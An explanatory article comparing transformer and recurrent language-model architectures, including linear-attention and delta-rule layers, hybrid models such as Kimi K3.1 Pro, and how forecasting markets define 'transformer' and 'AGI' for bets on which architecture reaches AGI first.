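# Will Transformers Reach AGI Before Other Architectures, and What Would Recurrent Models Need to Catch Up?

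## Transformers, recurrent models and the question between them

A transformer is a neural network that moves information between positions in a text mainly through an operation called attention. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and since about 2020 almost every leading language model has been a transformer or a close relative of one. Recurrent models, the older family, read a sequence in order and carry a memory of fixed size, called the state, from one step to the next. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but the term roughly means a system able to do the whole range of intellectual work that humans do. People who forecast AGI sometimes ask whether transformers, recurrent models, a mixture of the two or something else will get there first.

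Transformers and recurrent models share most of their design. Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. One part of each layer mixes information across positions, so that the vector for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. Another part, the feed-forward network, transforms each vector separately. The model uses the vector at the last position to assign a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the numbers inside the layers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Transformers and recurrent models differ mainly in the part that mixes positions, so engineers can replace one kind of layer with the other inside the same model.

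### Attention and its cost

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like the label on a file, and the value like the file's content. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the layer takes the dot product of the current query with every key, divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If two earlier tokens have scaled scores of 2 and 0, they get weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the 2017 model).

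In a model that writes text from left to right, each token is compared only with itself and the tokens before it. A text of n tokens therefore needs n(n+1)/2 comparisons per head and layer: about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000 tokens, and 500 billion for a million. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues put the work in an attention layer at n²d and in a recurrent layer at nd², where d is the length of the vectors, so attention does less work whenever the text is shorter than the vectors. This favored attention for their task, translating sentences, because their vectors had 512 entries or more. The quadratic growth became a problem later, when people wanted models to take in whole books and code repositories.

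While a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token, and since standard attention never discards entries, a query can in principle still retrieve a specific entry a million tokens later.

### From the LSTM to the transformer

A classic recurrent network has no such store. It updates its state with h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t). The network multiplies the previous state h_(t-1) and the new token's vector x_t by separate learned matrices, adds the results, and squashes the sum with a curved function such as tanh. The state h_t has the same size after ten tokens as after ten million. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), introduces these networks as a distinct way of representing time.

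Such networks were hard to train on long sequences. Training sends an error signal backwards through the steps, and because each step multiplies the signal, it tends to fade. At a factor of 0.9 per step, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the LSTM, a network whose memory cells have an inner path along which the error flows without shrinking. Learned multipliers called gates open or close access to that path. The paper's abstract reports learning across gaps of more than 1,000 steps. In 1999, Felix Gers added a forget gate, which lets the network clear its own state. Many, though not all, of the modern recurrent layers discussed below use descendants of that gate.

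By 2017, LSTMs and similar gated networks were the state of the art in language modelling and translation. The best translation systems already used attention to connect a recurrent network that processed the source sentence to another that generated the translation. Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent networks and kept attention.

The gain was largely in training speed. A recurrent network needs h_499 before it can compute h_500, so it must process a text one position at a time, while the graphics chips that train these models are fast only when they can do thousands of multiplications at once. An attention layer can process all positions together during training because the whole text is already available, with a mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones. The larger 2017 transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems, including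 combinations of several models, by more than 2 points on BLEU, a score for agreement with human translations. OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT followed in 2018. In 2020, scaling measurements favoured transformers over LSTMs and GPT-3 appeared. By then the leading labs had abandoned recurrent models.

This history is only limited evidence against recurrence. It shows that a network that must train one token at a time loses to one that can train on many tokens in parallel. Whether a fixed-size memory is good enough for language is a separate question, which nobody could test at scale until recurrent models could also train in parallel.

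### The modern linear recurrence

A recurrent model that trains in parallel can be derived from attention itself. Without the softmax, the output for a query q is the sum of (q·k_j) v_j over all earlier tokens j. Because the query is the same in every term, one can first sum the products of keys and values into a single matrix and then apply the query. Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) go through this rearrangement step by step in *Linear Attention Architectures*. The matrix is a fixed-size state that each new token adds to, so the computation per token no longer depends on the length of the text. The 2020 paper *Transformers are RNNs* made the idea widely known as linear attention.

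Early versions worked poorly. They only ever added to the state, so old entries piled up and a query for one value brought back bits of others. The sequence model researcher's usual remedy is to let the state forget and to let it correct itself. Both appear in the following update, which is the form of linear recurrence used from here on:

```
S_t = (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) Diag(a_t) S_(t-1) + b_t k_t v_t^T
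o_t = S_t^T q_t
```

The query, key and value of token t are q_t, k_t and v_t, as in attention, and o_t is the layer's output. The state S_t is a matrix with one row for each entry of the key and one column for each entry of the value. Diag(a_t) is a matrix with the forgetting gates, the entries of the vector a_t, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It shrinks each row of the old state by its own factor, usually between 0 and 1. I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. The number b_t, also between 0 and 1 in the standard versions, sets the strength of the edit. If the key has length 1, the factor in brackets removes a share b_t of what the state held under that key, and the last term writes the same share of the new value in its place.

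Erasing under a key before writing there is the delta rule. The name comes from an equivalent way of putting it: the layer looks up what the state already returns for the key and writes only the difference from the new value. (Cerruti and colleagues, like the authors of several papers on these models, write the state transposed, which reverses the order of the factors.)

In this example, a text first places a parcel in Lyon and later in Oslo. The key k = (1, 0) stands for the parcel's location, the value (3, 1) for Lyon and the value (0, 2) for Oslo. Real models learn their vectors, and individual entries rarely have such a clear meaning. All gates and b are set to 1, and the state starts empty.

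```
Step 1, write Lyon:   S_1 = k v^T = | 3  1 |
                                    | 0  0 |
        read, q = (1, 0):   o = (3, 1)     Lyon

Step 2, erase:   (I - k k^T) S_1 = | 0  0 |
                                   | 0  0 |
        write Oslo:          S_2 = | 0  2 |
                                   | 0  0 |
        read, q = (1, 0):   o = (0, 2)     Oslo
```

Without the erasing factor, the second read would return (3, 3), the sum of the two cities, which matches neither. With b = 0.5 it would return (1.5, 1.5), halfway between them. An attention layer would keep both entries in its cache and would have to use other cues, such as position, to determine that the later one counts. But it could still retrieve where the parcel was before Oslo if that were needed later in the text, which is no longer possible from this state.

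The example also shows how the state runs out of room. A second fact under the key (0, 1) would fit in the empty row without disturbing the first, but a third key has to overlap with at least one of the others. For example, the query (0.6, 0.8) returns (0, 1.2) from S_2, which is a weakened version of the value for Oslo, even though the query was about something else. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, state the general limit that the number of pairs the state can hold without interference cannot exceed the length of the key. That length is 128 per head in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, according to Raschka in *Beyond Standard LLMs*. By his formulas for the two kinds of memory, a state of that size takes up as much space as the uncompressed keys and values of 64 tokens. Models have many heads and layers and need not keep every token, so this figure doesn't measure how much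 text they can use. The limit does explain why the whole family has trouble with exact recall.

Several named architectures are settings of the same equation:

| Forgetting gates a_t | Erasing factor | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| all 1 | left out | linear attention (2020) |
| one number for the whole head | left out | Mamba-2, up to details |
| all 1 | kept | DeltaNet |
| one number for the whole head | kept | Gated DeltaNet |
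| a separate number for each row | kept | Kimi Delta Attention |

Mamba-2 can only fade everything in a head at once, and DeltaNet can only edit one key at a time, so it is slow to clear out stale material when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues combined the two in Gated DeltaNet. A year later, *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese lab Moonshot, gave each row, or channel, its own gate, so that a head can keep some features for a long time while it drops others. A gate of 0.99 leaves about 60 per cent of a row after 50 tokens, and a gate of 0.9 leaves 0.5 per cent. According to *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026), Qwen models use the scalar gate, and models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Upstage use the per-channel gate. In the equation, b_t controls both how much to erase and how much to write. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026)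 splits it into two sets of gates.

What makes any of this trainable at scale is that the update is linear in the state. Write A_t for everything that multiplies S_(t-1) and B_t for the term added at the end. Two steps then combine into one:

```
S_2 = (A_2 A_1) S_0 + (A_2 B_1 + B_2)
```

Both brackets depend only on the tokens, so a chip can compute them before it has S_0. The tanh in a classic recurrent network prevents this, because the old state can't be factored out of a nonlinear function. In practice, training software splits the text into chunks, computes each chunk with large matrix products, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. There was no efficient way to do this for the delta rule until 2024, and Yang and colleagues say that is why DeltaNet had received little attention since 2021.

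### The return of recurrence, and hybrids

Linear attention was one of several routes back to recurrence. *The End of Transformers?* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) also traces state space models, which came from control theory and reached language through a model called S4, and RWKV, a 2023 recurrent design with per-channel decay. Mamba, released in December 2023, is a state space model whose update depends on the token it is reading, whereas S4 applied the same update to every token. For a few months, people who wanted to replace attention had high hopes for Mamba. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, that first wave of models faded because they were awkward to implement and train and "fell over a bit when scaled up".

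The designs that lasted are hybrids, which mix attention layers with recurrent layers. Fichtl and colleagues distinguish striped hybrids, in which the two kinds of layer alternate, from fusion hybrids, in which both process the same input in parallel and the model combines their outputs. Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear are striped, with three recurrent layers for every full attention layer. Raschka says they keep some attention layers because the recurrent layers' fixed-size state is a bottleneck. Models with no full attention layers, such as pure Mamba or RWKV models, are called attention-free.

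### What "recurrent" can mean

Much confusion in arguments about transformers and AGI comes from the word "recurrent", which people use for three different loops.

The recurrence described so far runs along the text, with a layer passing a fixed-size state from each token to the next. LSTMs, Mamba and Kimi Delta Attention have this kind of recurrence, but a standard transformer does not.

Recurrence in depth means repeating layers while processing a single token. A looped transformer sends each vector through the same layers more than once before making a prediction, which adds computation without adding weights. It can keep ordinary attention and a KV cache that grows with the text, so it may be recurrent in depth without having a fixed-size memory.

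The last kind goes through the written text. Vaswani and colleagues' model already took each symbol it had produced as input for the next, and every chatbot does the same. When a model writes out a chain of thought, intermediate text that precedes its answer, it can store results in that text and use them over thousands of steps. The text serves as a memory that anyone can read, but it grows by only one token at a time. The complaint that transformers "cannot loop" is therefore true only of a single pass through a standard transformer.

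### Two questions that have become harder to state

To forecast whether transformers will reach AGI before other architectures, one has to decide which models count as transformers, and this is harder now than it was in 2020. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by Raschka, counts 93 layers in the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, of which 69 are Kimi Delta Attention, which is recurrent, and 24 are a sparse form of attention. By number of layers it is a recurrent model. But its developers call the recurrent layers attention, and if the other 24 do most of the long-range retrieval, there is a case for calling it a transformer. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists Kimi Linear under "transformers with SSM components" (SSM is short for state space model) and some models from IBM and Nvidia as SSMs with transformer components, but concedes that they could all go in one category. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra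 reportedly repeats its own layers, which raises the same difficulty for the second sense of recurrence. The closed labs also publish little about their designs. The Interconnects essay put the chance that one of the three leading closed models is recurrent at around even, and called this a total guess.

The other question, what recurrent models would need to catch up, assumes that they are behind. Zhang and colleagues report that their hybrid beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. A forecaster who counts hybrids as recurrent could conclude from this that recurrent models are well on their way to catching up, or already have. Catching up is harder if only attention-free models count, because they must do without the full-attention layers that still make up a quarter of the layers in Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear.

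## How to word the question so that it can be settled

Two forecasters could agree about every layer of a future model and still disagree about whether a transformer reached AGI first. To avoid this, they need to agree in advance on which designs count as transformers, which test makes a system AGI, whether "first" means built, announced or released, and who settles the question if the developer keeps the design secret. Most of the several public bets and forecasting questions on the subject leave at least one of these points open.

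### The Rush–Frankle wager and its copies

The best-known bet concerns language benchmarks rather than AGI. Jonathan Frankle, later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet that a "Transformer-like" model would hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against him. In an interview for Potts' *Podcast episode* (2022), Rush said that S4, the state space model that came before Mamba, had prompted the bet, and that he now expected to lose. A very large model takes years of planning, so labs are conservative about its design, and hardware built for transformers makes other designs even harder to try. In a podcast interview that TubeGraph summarizes, Frankle argued from history that good architectures are so hard to find that the field took about a generation to reach the current one.

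The proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like". Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise in repeated passes. Rush was unsure whether one built mostly from self-attention would count, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

The forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold both have versions of the wager, with very different probabilities. Metaculus was at 98% in November 2026, while Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, where people trade with play money, was at 64% in April 2026. The difference in dates does not explain the gap, which was about as wide in 2025, when Metaculus was at 90% in September and Manifold was at 56% in August.

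Low participation is part of the explanation. Only 20 people had forecast on Metaculus. Manifold had 129 traders, but just three of them joined between August 2025 and April 2026, and total trading rose only from about 23,000 to 25,000 units of play money. With so little trading, a wrong price can last a long time.

Manifold's question uses "Transformer-like" where Metaculus uses "transformer models". The looser term should make a yes more likely, which would push the probabilities the other way.

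The remaining question is whether hybrids count as transformers. On Manifold, one user relayed a ruling from Rush that a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks, is a transformer if its experts are. Another user asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, but the reply was about retrieval systems and didn't settle the matter. A ruling on hybrids could change the price a lot. If a forecaster gives 30% to attention-only models leading the benchmarks, 65% to hybrids and 5% to anything else, the right price is 95% if hybrids count and 30% if they don't. If the two rulings are equally likely, it is about 63%, close to Manifold's price.

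The two sites nearly agreed on older questions with clearer rules, which fits this explanation. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stood at 97% in December 2025. Its creator had promised to count anything still recognizable as a modified transformer, to require a rival to differ from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and to resolve close calls as yes. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) was at 94% a month before it closed. But both questions were about to close, which removes most of the uncertainty whatever the wording. And the one Manifold trader who explained a recent sale on the wager market gave up a bet against transformers because researchers seemed to be turning from new architectures to reinforcement learning, and did not mention hybrids.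 Ambiguity about hybrids is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the gap.

The market closest to the AGI question is Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* Traders had it at 51% in early February 2026 and 44% later that month. The market is void if there is no AGI by 2049, so its price is the probability that the first AGI is a transformer, given that AGI arrives by then. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher and forecaster, wrote Manifold's *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, which stood at 31% in February 2026 with eight traders. It resolves as no if nobody has documented a robotic AGI by 2100, so its price also includes the chance that none appears. A trader who saw a 70% chance of a robotic AGI by then, and a 44% chance that it would be transformer-like if it appeared, would arrive at 31%, so the two prices may reflect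 the same opinion about architecture.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro under the AGI market's rule

Under the rule in Manifold's AGI market, a model is a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by the number of parameters (learned weights) in the relevant layers. Standard and linear attention both count. Recurrence, convolution and state space operations do not, and the creator gives Mamba, RWKV and S4 as examples.

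Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers out of 93, or 74%. The rule calls for parameters, though. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists the dimensions for K3, the July 2026 model that K3.1 Pro updates. Vectors have 7,168 entries, and each mixing layer has 96 heads of size 128, or 12,288 entries in all. The other 24 layers in K3 use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which squeezes queries, keys and values through smaller matrices to save memory. A rough count, leaving out small components, goes as follows:

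```
One KDA layer
  queries, keys, values, gate, output   5 x 7,168 x 12,288  = 440 million
One MLA layer
  gate, output                          2 x 7,168 x 12,288  = 176 million
  compressed queries, keys, values                            56 million

total  232 million

69 KDA layers   30.4 billion      about 85%
24 MLA layers    5.6 billion      about 15%
```

If the gate in the MLA layers is much smaller than assumed here, the KDA share is closer to 90%. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro keeps all the KDA layers and replaces the MLA layers with a sparse form of attention. Each sparse layer would need more than five times the parameters of an MLA layer to bring the KDA share below half.

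So counting parameters doesn't change the answer for this model, but it could for others. A model with 60 of these MLA layers and 40 KDA layers would have mostly attention layers, but 56% of its mixing parameters would be in KDA. Each MLA layer has fewer mixing parameters only because its designers compressed it. Parameter count is also a poor measure of mixing because an attention layer stores information about the text in its KV cache, which is not made of parameters.

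K3.1 Pro counts as a transformer if its KDA layers are classed as linear attention, because all 93 of its layers are then attention. If KDA is classed as recurrence, attention has 10 to 15% of the mixing parameters and the model is not a transformer.

Engineers describe the same layers as both linear attention and recurrent. SGLang, a project that makes software for running models, labels KDA as linear attention and describes it in the same line as "a fixed-size recurrent state overwritten in place". Interconnects calls such layers recurrent neural network modules. The newsletter Latent Space refers to "RWKV linear attention layers", for which the market's rule would give contradictory answers because it admits linear attention but excludes RWKV.

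Mathematics doesn't give a better way to separate transformers from other architectures. Dubach points to a 2024 proof by Albert Gu and Tri Dao that state space models and attention without the softmax are two views of the same computation. In the general update given earlier, KDA is further from plain linear attention than Mamba-2 is, yet the rule excludes Mamba by name and not KDA.

For ambiguous cases, the rule relies on how the developers market the model, but their description may not settle the question. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3* lists the architecture as "Mixture-of-Experts", and the word "transformer" does not appear in the description. An outside article, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, does call it a mixture-of-experts transformer, but only the developers' own description counts. A judge applying the rule literally would probably still classify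 K3.1 Pro as a transformer, because Moonshot lists KDA as an attention mechanism and the rule allows linear attention. That would be an odd result for a market whose definition starts from self-attention as Vaswani and colleagues introduced it.

### Other designs under the same rules

Barnett's robotic AGI market has a much broader definition. It allows recurrent layers alongside self-attention, memory layers, recurrent connections and adaptive computation time, which lets a model spend more steps on some inputs than on others. K3.1 Pro would easily qualify except for one clause, which requires positional encoding, an explicit signal of each token's position. Raschka notes that Kimi K3 has no positional encoding in any layer. Barnett is very unlikely to have meant to exclude a model for that reason, but a judge who read the clause literally could.

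Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, which stood at 27% in April 2026, takes the opposite approach. Its creator counts any "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as a new architecture, provided it also matches ordinary transformers at most tasks and clearly beats them in some important respect. The last column of the table covers only the design condition.

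| Design | AGI market | Robotic AGI market | New-architecture market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | transformer only if KDA is attention | transformer, except for positional encoding | probably new |
| looped transformer | transformer | transformer | probably not new |
| Mamba or RWKV model without attention | not a transformer | not a transformer | new |
| text diffusion model built on self-attention | transformer | transformer | new |

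In a looped transformer, tokens still exchange information through attention, so the loop doesn't affect how the AGI market's rule classifies it. The same would apply to GPT-6 Astra if the reports about its design are right and it uses ordinary attention. A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage and refines it in several steps instead of writing one token at a time. This changes how the model generates text, not how it mixes information across positions, and Barnett's list explicitly allows parallel decoding. The creator of the new-architecture market still counts diffusion as new.

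Attention-free models such as Mamba and RWKV are easy to classify, but a model made entirely of DeltaNet layers is harder. It has no full attention, yet its developers could reasonably describe it as linear attention. If they did and the model reached AGI first, the AGI market would resolve in favor of transformers.

### Which AGI

The choice of AGI definition affects the answer because different definitions pick out different systems, possibly years apart. Metaculus has the most detailed one, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces. A single system must do all of the following:

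- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to tell it from a human
- assemble a complex model car, given a suitable robot body and written instructions
- score at least 75% on every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt

The system must also be unified enough to report on its progress while it builds the car, for example. The two written tests are probably within reach of current models. Moonshot reports 93.5% for Kimi K3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The car and the long Turing test are harder to meet, and Metaculus still had the question open in October 2026.

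Manifold's *AGI When?* requires only that an AI pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Its traders treat 2049 as the last possible year, the same cutoff as in the transformer market, so that market probably uses this definition too. However, passing requires deception. One trader sold out of the market, arguing that labs train their best models not to pose as human, which could delay a pass by years after the models are capable enough. Traders also cite an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but that test lasted five minutes.

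Economic definitions don't require an AI to pretend to be human. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post by a group of forecasters, proposes measuring GDP growth or AI's share of the inputs to GDP. The commenter also points out that an AI might transform the economy while judges could still tell it from a human, and that regulation or cost could keep an AI that passes the Turing test from having much economic effect.

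Whether AGI is already here depends on the standard. A February 2026 article in *Nature*, cited by a trader on Manifold, argues that AI already has human-level intelligence. If so, the first AGI is an existing model, and we only need to find out how its developers built it. Nobody has yet shown a system that meets Metaculus' criteria, and even these may be too easy. The seven traders in a Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance at 76% that the system that meets them will fall short of what the market's creator would call AGI.

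### First, and according to whom

The answer may depend on whether "first" means built, announced or released. Suppose one lab finishes a hybrid that would qualify as AGI in March but uses it only internally, and another lab announces a qualifying attention-only model in May. The hybrid wins if "first" means built, and the attention-only model wins if it means announced. Outsiders may not learn of the hybrid for years. The release date can also be ambiguous. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16, 2026, but published the weights, which let outsiders check the design, on July 27.

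Metaculus uses the date when the public could first read about the system and its abilities, which is the most practical choice because anyone can check it. Metaculus also accepts a confident, credible statement from the developers as proof that a system meets the criteria. This is riskier. *Forecasting AGI*, an analysis of such markets, warns that a company might announce AGI to promote its products. Metaculus's other option, a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, is safer.

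The question is harder to settle when a model's design is secret. The AGI market then falls back on how the model is marketed, which gives a quick but biased answer, since the T in GPT stands for transformer. OpenAI could replace most of the attention in a GPT model without announcing it, and the name alone would still support a yes. In Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which stood at 63% in September 2025, Barnett instead waits for information about the architecture before resolving the market. This avoids guessing, but the market may never resolve.

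A market that depends on one person's judgment can also lose that person. The creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and several related markets deleted their account, and traders had to discuss what the rules should be. A question about AGI may have to stay open for decades, so it needs a way to replace its judges.

### A three-way wording

Much of the trouble comes from forcing hybrids into a yes or a no. Researchers already treat them as a class of their own. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, set a transformer, Olmo 3, against a matched hybrid, and Ai2, the institute where they work, describes the two as having different strengths. A forecasting question can use the same division:

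> **Will the first AGI be attention only, hybrid or attention-free?** AGI means a system that meets Metaculus' criteria for a general AI system, in the judgment of three people whom the author names in advance and who choose a replacement if one of them leaves. The first AGI is the system whose qualifying abilities became public earliest. If it consists of several models, the judges classify the one that does most of the reasoning and planning. A model is *attention only* if every layer that mixes positions keeps separate entries for individual tokens and retrieves from them. It is *hybrid* if some layers can retrieve the separate entry of any token in the text and others mix positions differently, for example through a fixed-size state. Any other model is *attention-free*. Mixing that spans 16 tokens or fewer does not count. Repeating layers, or writing tokens in an unusual order, does not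 change the class. The judges rely on published weights and code, then on technical reports, then on the developer's public statements. If these do not settle the class within two years, the question is void.

This wording classifies layers by what they store, whatever they are called. K3.1 Pro is a hybrid. Its KDA layers carry a fixed-size state, while each of its sparse attention layers, according to Raschka, selects up to 2,048 positions for a query but keeps all earlier tokens available for the next one. A looped transformer is attention-only if its layers are, and so is a diffusion model built on self-attention. Models made entirely of Mamba, RWKV or DeltaNet layers are attention-free, even if their developers call them linear attention. The 16-token allowance is arbitrary, but without one, a model such as Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling could count as a hybrid just because it includes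 short convolutions.

The options in Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* overlap because they aren't tied to the AGI's design. In May 2026, its nine traders gave 7% to transformers alone, 50% to transformers plus further breakthroughs, 5% to another kind of large foundation model such as Mamba, and 38% to a new paradigm. An AGI with 90% Mamba layers and 10% attention could fit the second or third option. The resolution criteria, which the creator says an AI generated, don't settle which one applies because they cover only yes and no.

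The middle class in the three-way wording, hybrids, is very wide. It includes both a model with one attention layer in a hundred and a model with one recurrent layer in a hundred, so the judges should publish the share of each kind of layer along with the class. Voiding the question also creates a bias if labs are more secretive about unusual designs, because the cases that are not voided will then include too many ordinary transformers. Forecasters can deal with this by giving a separate probability that the question is voided.

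## How to tell what today's leading models are built from

Forecasters have poor evidence about how the best models are built, because only Anthropic can inspect the architecture of Claude Fable 5.2. The evidence is good for open models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores lower but which anyone can download and inspect.

### Weights, code, labels and announcements

An open-weight release normally includes a configuration file with the settings that software needs to build the network before loading the weights. SemiAnalysis read Kimi K3's file, which specifies 93 layers and lists the full-attention ones by number, starting with 4 and 8. codepointer writes in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that every fourth layer uses full attention, as does the last. That makes 24 full-attention layers (23 multiples of four, plus layer 93) and leaves 69 that use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).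 Moonshot's model card gives the same numbers.

A wrong configuration file usually comes to light quickly, because the weights don't fit the network it describes. K3 had a similar problem on a small scale. Each KDA layer has a learned parameter, A_log, that helps set how fast the state fades. Moonshot's code expected 96 numbers per layer, one for each head, but the weights file held 128, so the model failed to load. *Fix A_log loading via checkpoint-side slice instead of resizing the model parameter*, a proposed repair, reports an inspection of the raw bytes in all 69 KDA layers. The dispute was only about the parameter's size, but it confirmed that those layers store a decay setting, which ordinary attention doesn't have.

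The software that runs a model is another way to check its architecture. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes building memory management for two kinds of state, one of them recurrent. A model with attention in every layer would not need this. LMSYS's engineers worked with Moonshot, so they are not fully independent, but the code is public.

Labels are much weaker evidence. NVIDIA (2026) lists K3's architecture type as "Transformer", although about three quarters of its layers are recurrent. The tag "Transformers" on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page is even less informative, since it refers to the Transformers software library, which also loads recurrent models.

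Even accurate announcements can omit details that a forecaster needs. When Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026, it had not yet disclosed the number of active parameters (those used for any one token), according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The model card later listed 104 billion. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* described the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and complete tasks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reasonably took the description to mean the same base with different post-training, and warned that outsiders could not check the company's numbers until it released the weights. After the release, the configuration showed that 24 of the 93 layers had also changed.

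A technical report adds the developers' reasons and experiments. Outsiders can check the structure it describes against the weights, so K3's layer count is close to certain. But they can't retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters to see whether each choice helped, so the evidence that K3's recurrent layers are beneficial comes largely from Moonshot itself.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot first tested the design on a smaller model, Kimi Linear, which was released in October 2025 and has 48 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Zhang and colleagues reported that this hybrid beat full attention under the same training recipe. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Base* reports that the model scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, at about the speed of full attention. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks, it scored 84.3 with texts of 128,000 tokens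 and ran almost four times as fast as full attention. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up production version of this model, nearly 60 times larger.

K3 uses KDA layers mainly to reduce the memory needed for long texts. It accepts about a million tokens, and codepointer calculates that its cache grows by 27 KiB per token. The figure would be 105 KiB if all 93 layers used multi-head latent attention (MLA), the compressed attention in the 24 layers that don't use KDA. At the full length, the cache takes up about 29 gigabytes instead of 112.

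Moonshot reports in its launch post that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as its predecessor, K2. That figure combines the effects of KDA, a new way of connecting layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes, so the gain can't be credited to recurrence, and most of it may come from the other changes. Moonshot also concedes that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, which is easy to believe because it is against the company's interest to say so.

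In K3.1 Pro's 24 sparse layers, a small learned component called the indexer selects at most 2,048 positions for each query to read, about 0.2% of a million-token text. The method, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, comes from a rival lab. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article for the Chinese site IT Home, Moonshot's reason was again the computation that long contexts require. The model originally used full attention in one layer in four, but now no layer reads the whole text at every step.

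### The other open models

Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with sparse attention, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* already listed it in early September 2026, seven weeks before K3.1 Pro came out. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters, and 34 of its 45 layers are recurrent. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Alibaba first tried that ratio in Qwen3-Next, and Qwen3.6 kept the design.

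| Model | Total parameters | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA | 24 MLA |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA | 24 sparse |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 34 KDA | 11 sparse |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 full |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 full |
| MiniMax M1 | 456 billion | 70 lightning attention | 10 full |
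| MiniMax M2 | 230 billion | none | all full |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | none | all compressed |

In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, 23 of the 29 layers that mix positions (79%) are recurrent Mamba-2 layers, a slightly higher share than in K3. Total layer counts can mislead because companies count differently. Nvidia gives Nano 52 layers because it counts the 23 feed-forward layers separately, while Moonshot counts a mixing part and the feed-forward part after it as one layer. The Nemotron 3 family also includes Super, with 120 billion parameters, and Ultra, with 550 billion.

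Most of these hybrids use about three recurrent layers for every attention layer, although their recurrent updates differ between labs. This is some evidence that the ratio works, but it is weaker than if four labs had found the ratio independently, because the labs read each other's papers and Z.ai uses Moonshot's layer.

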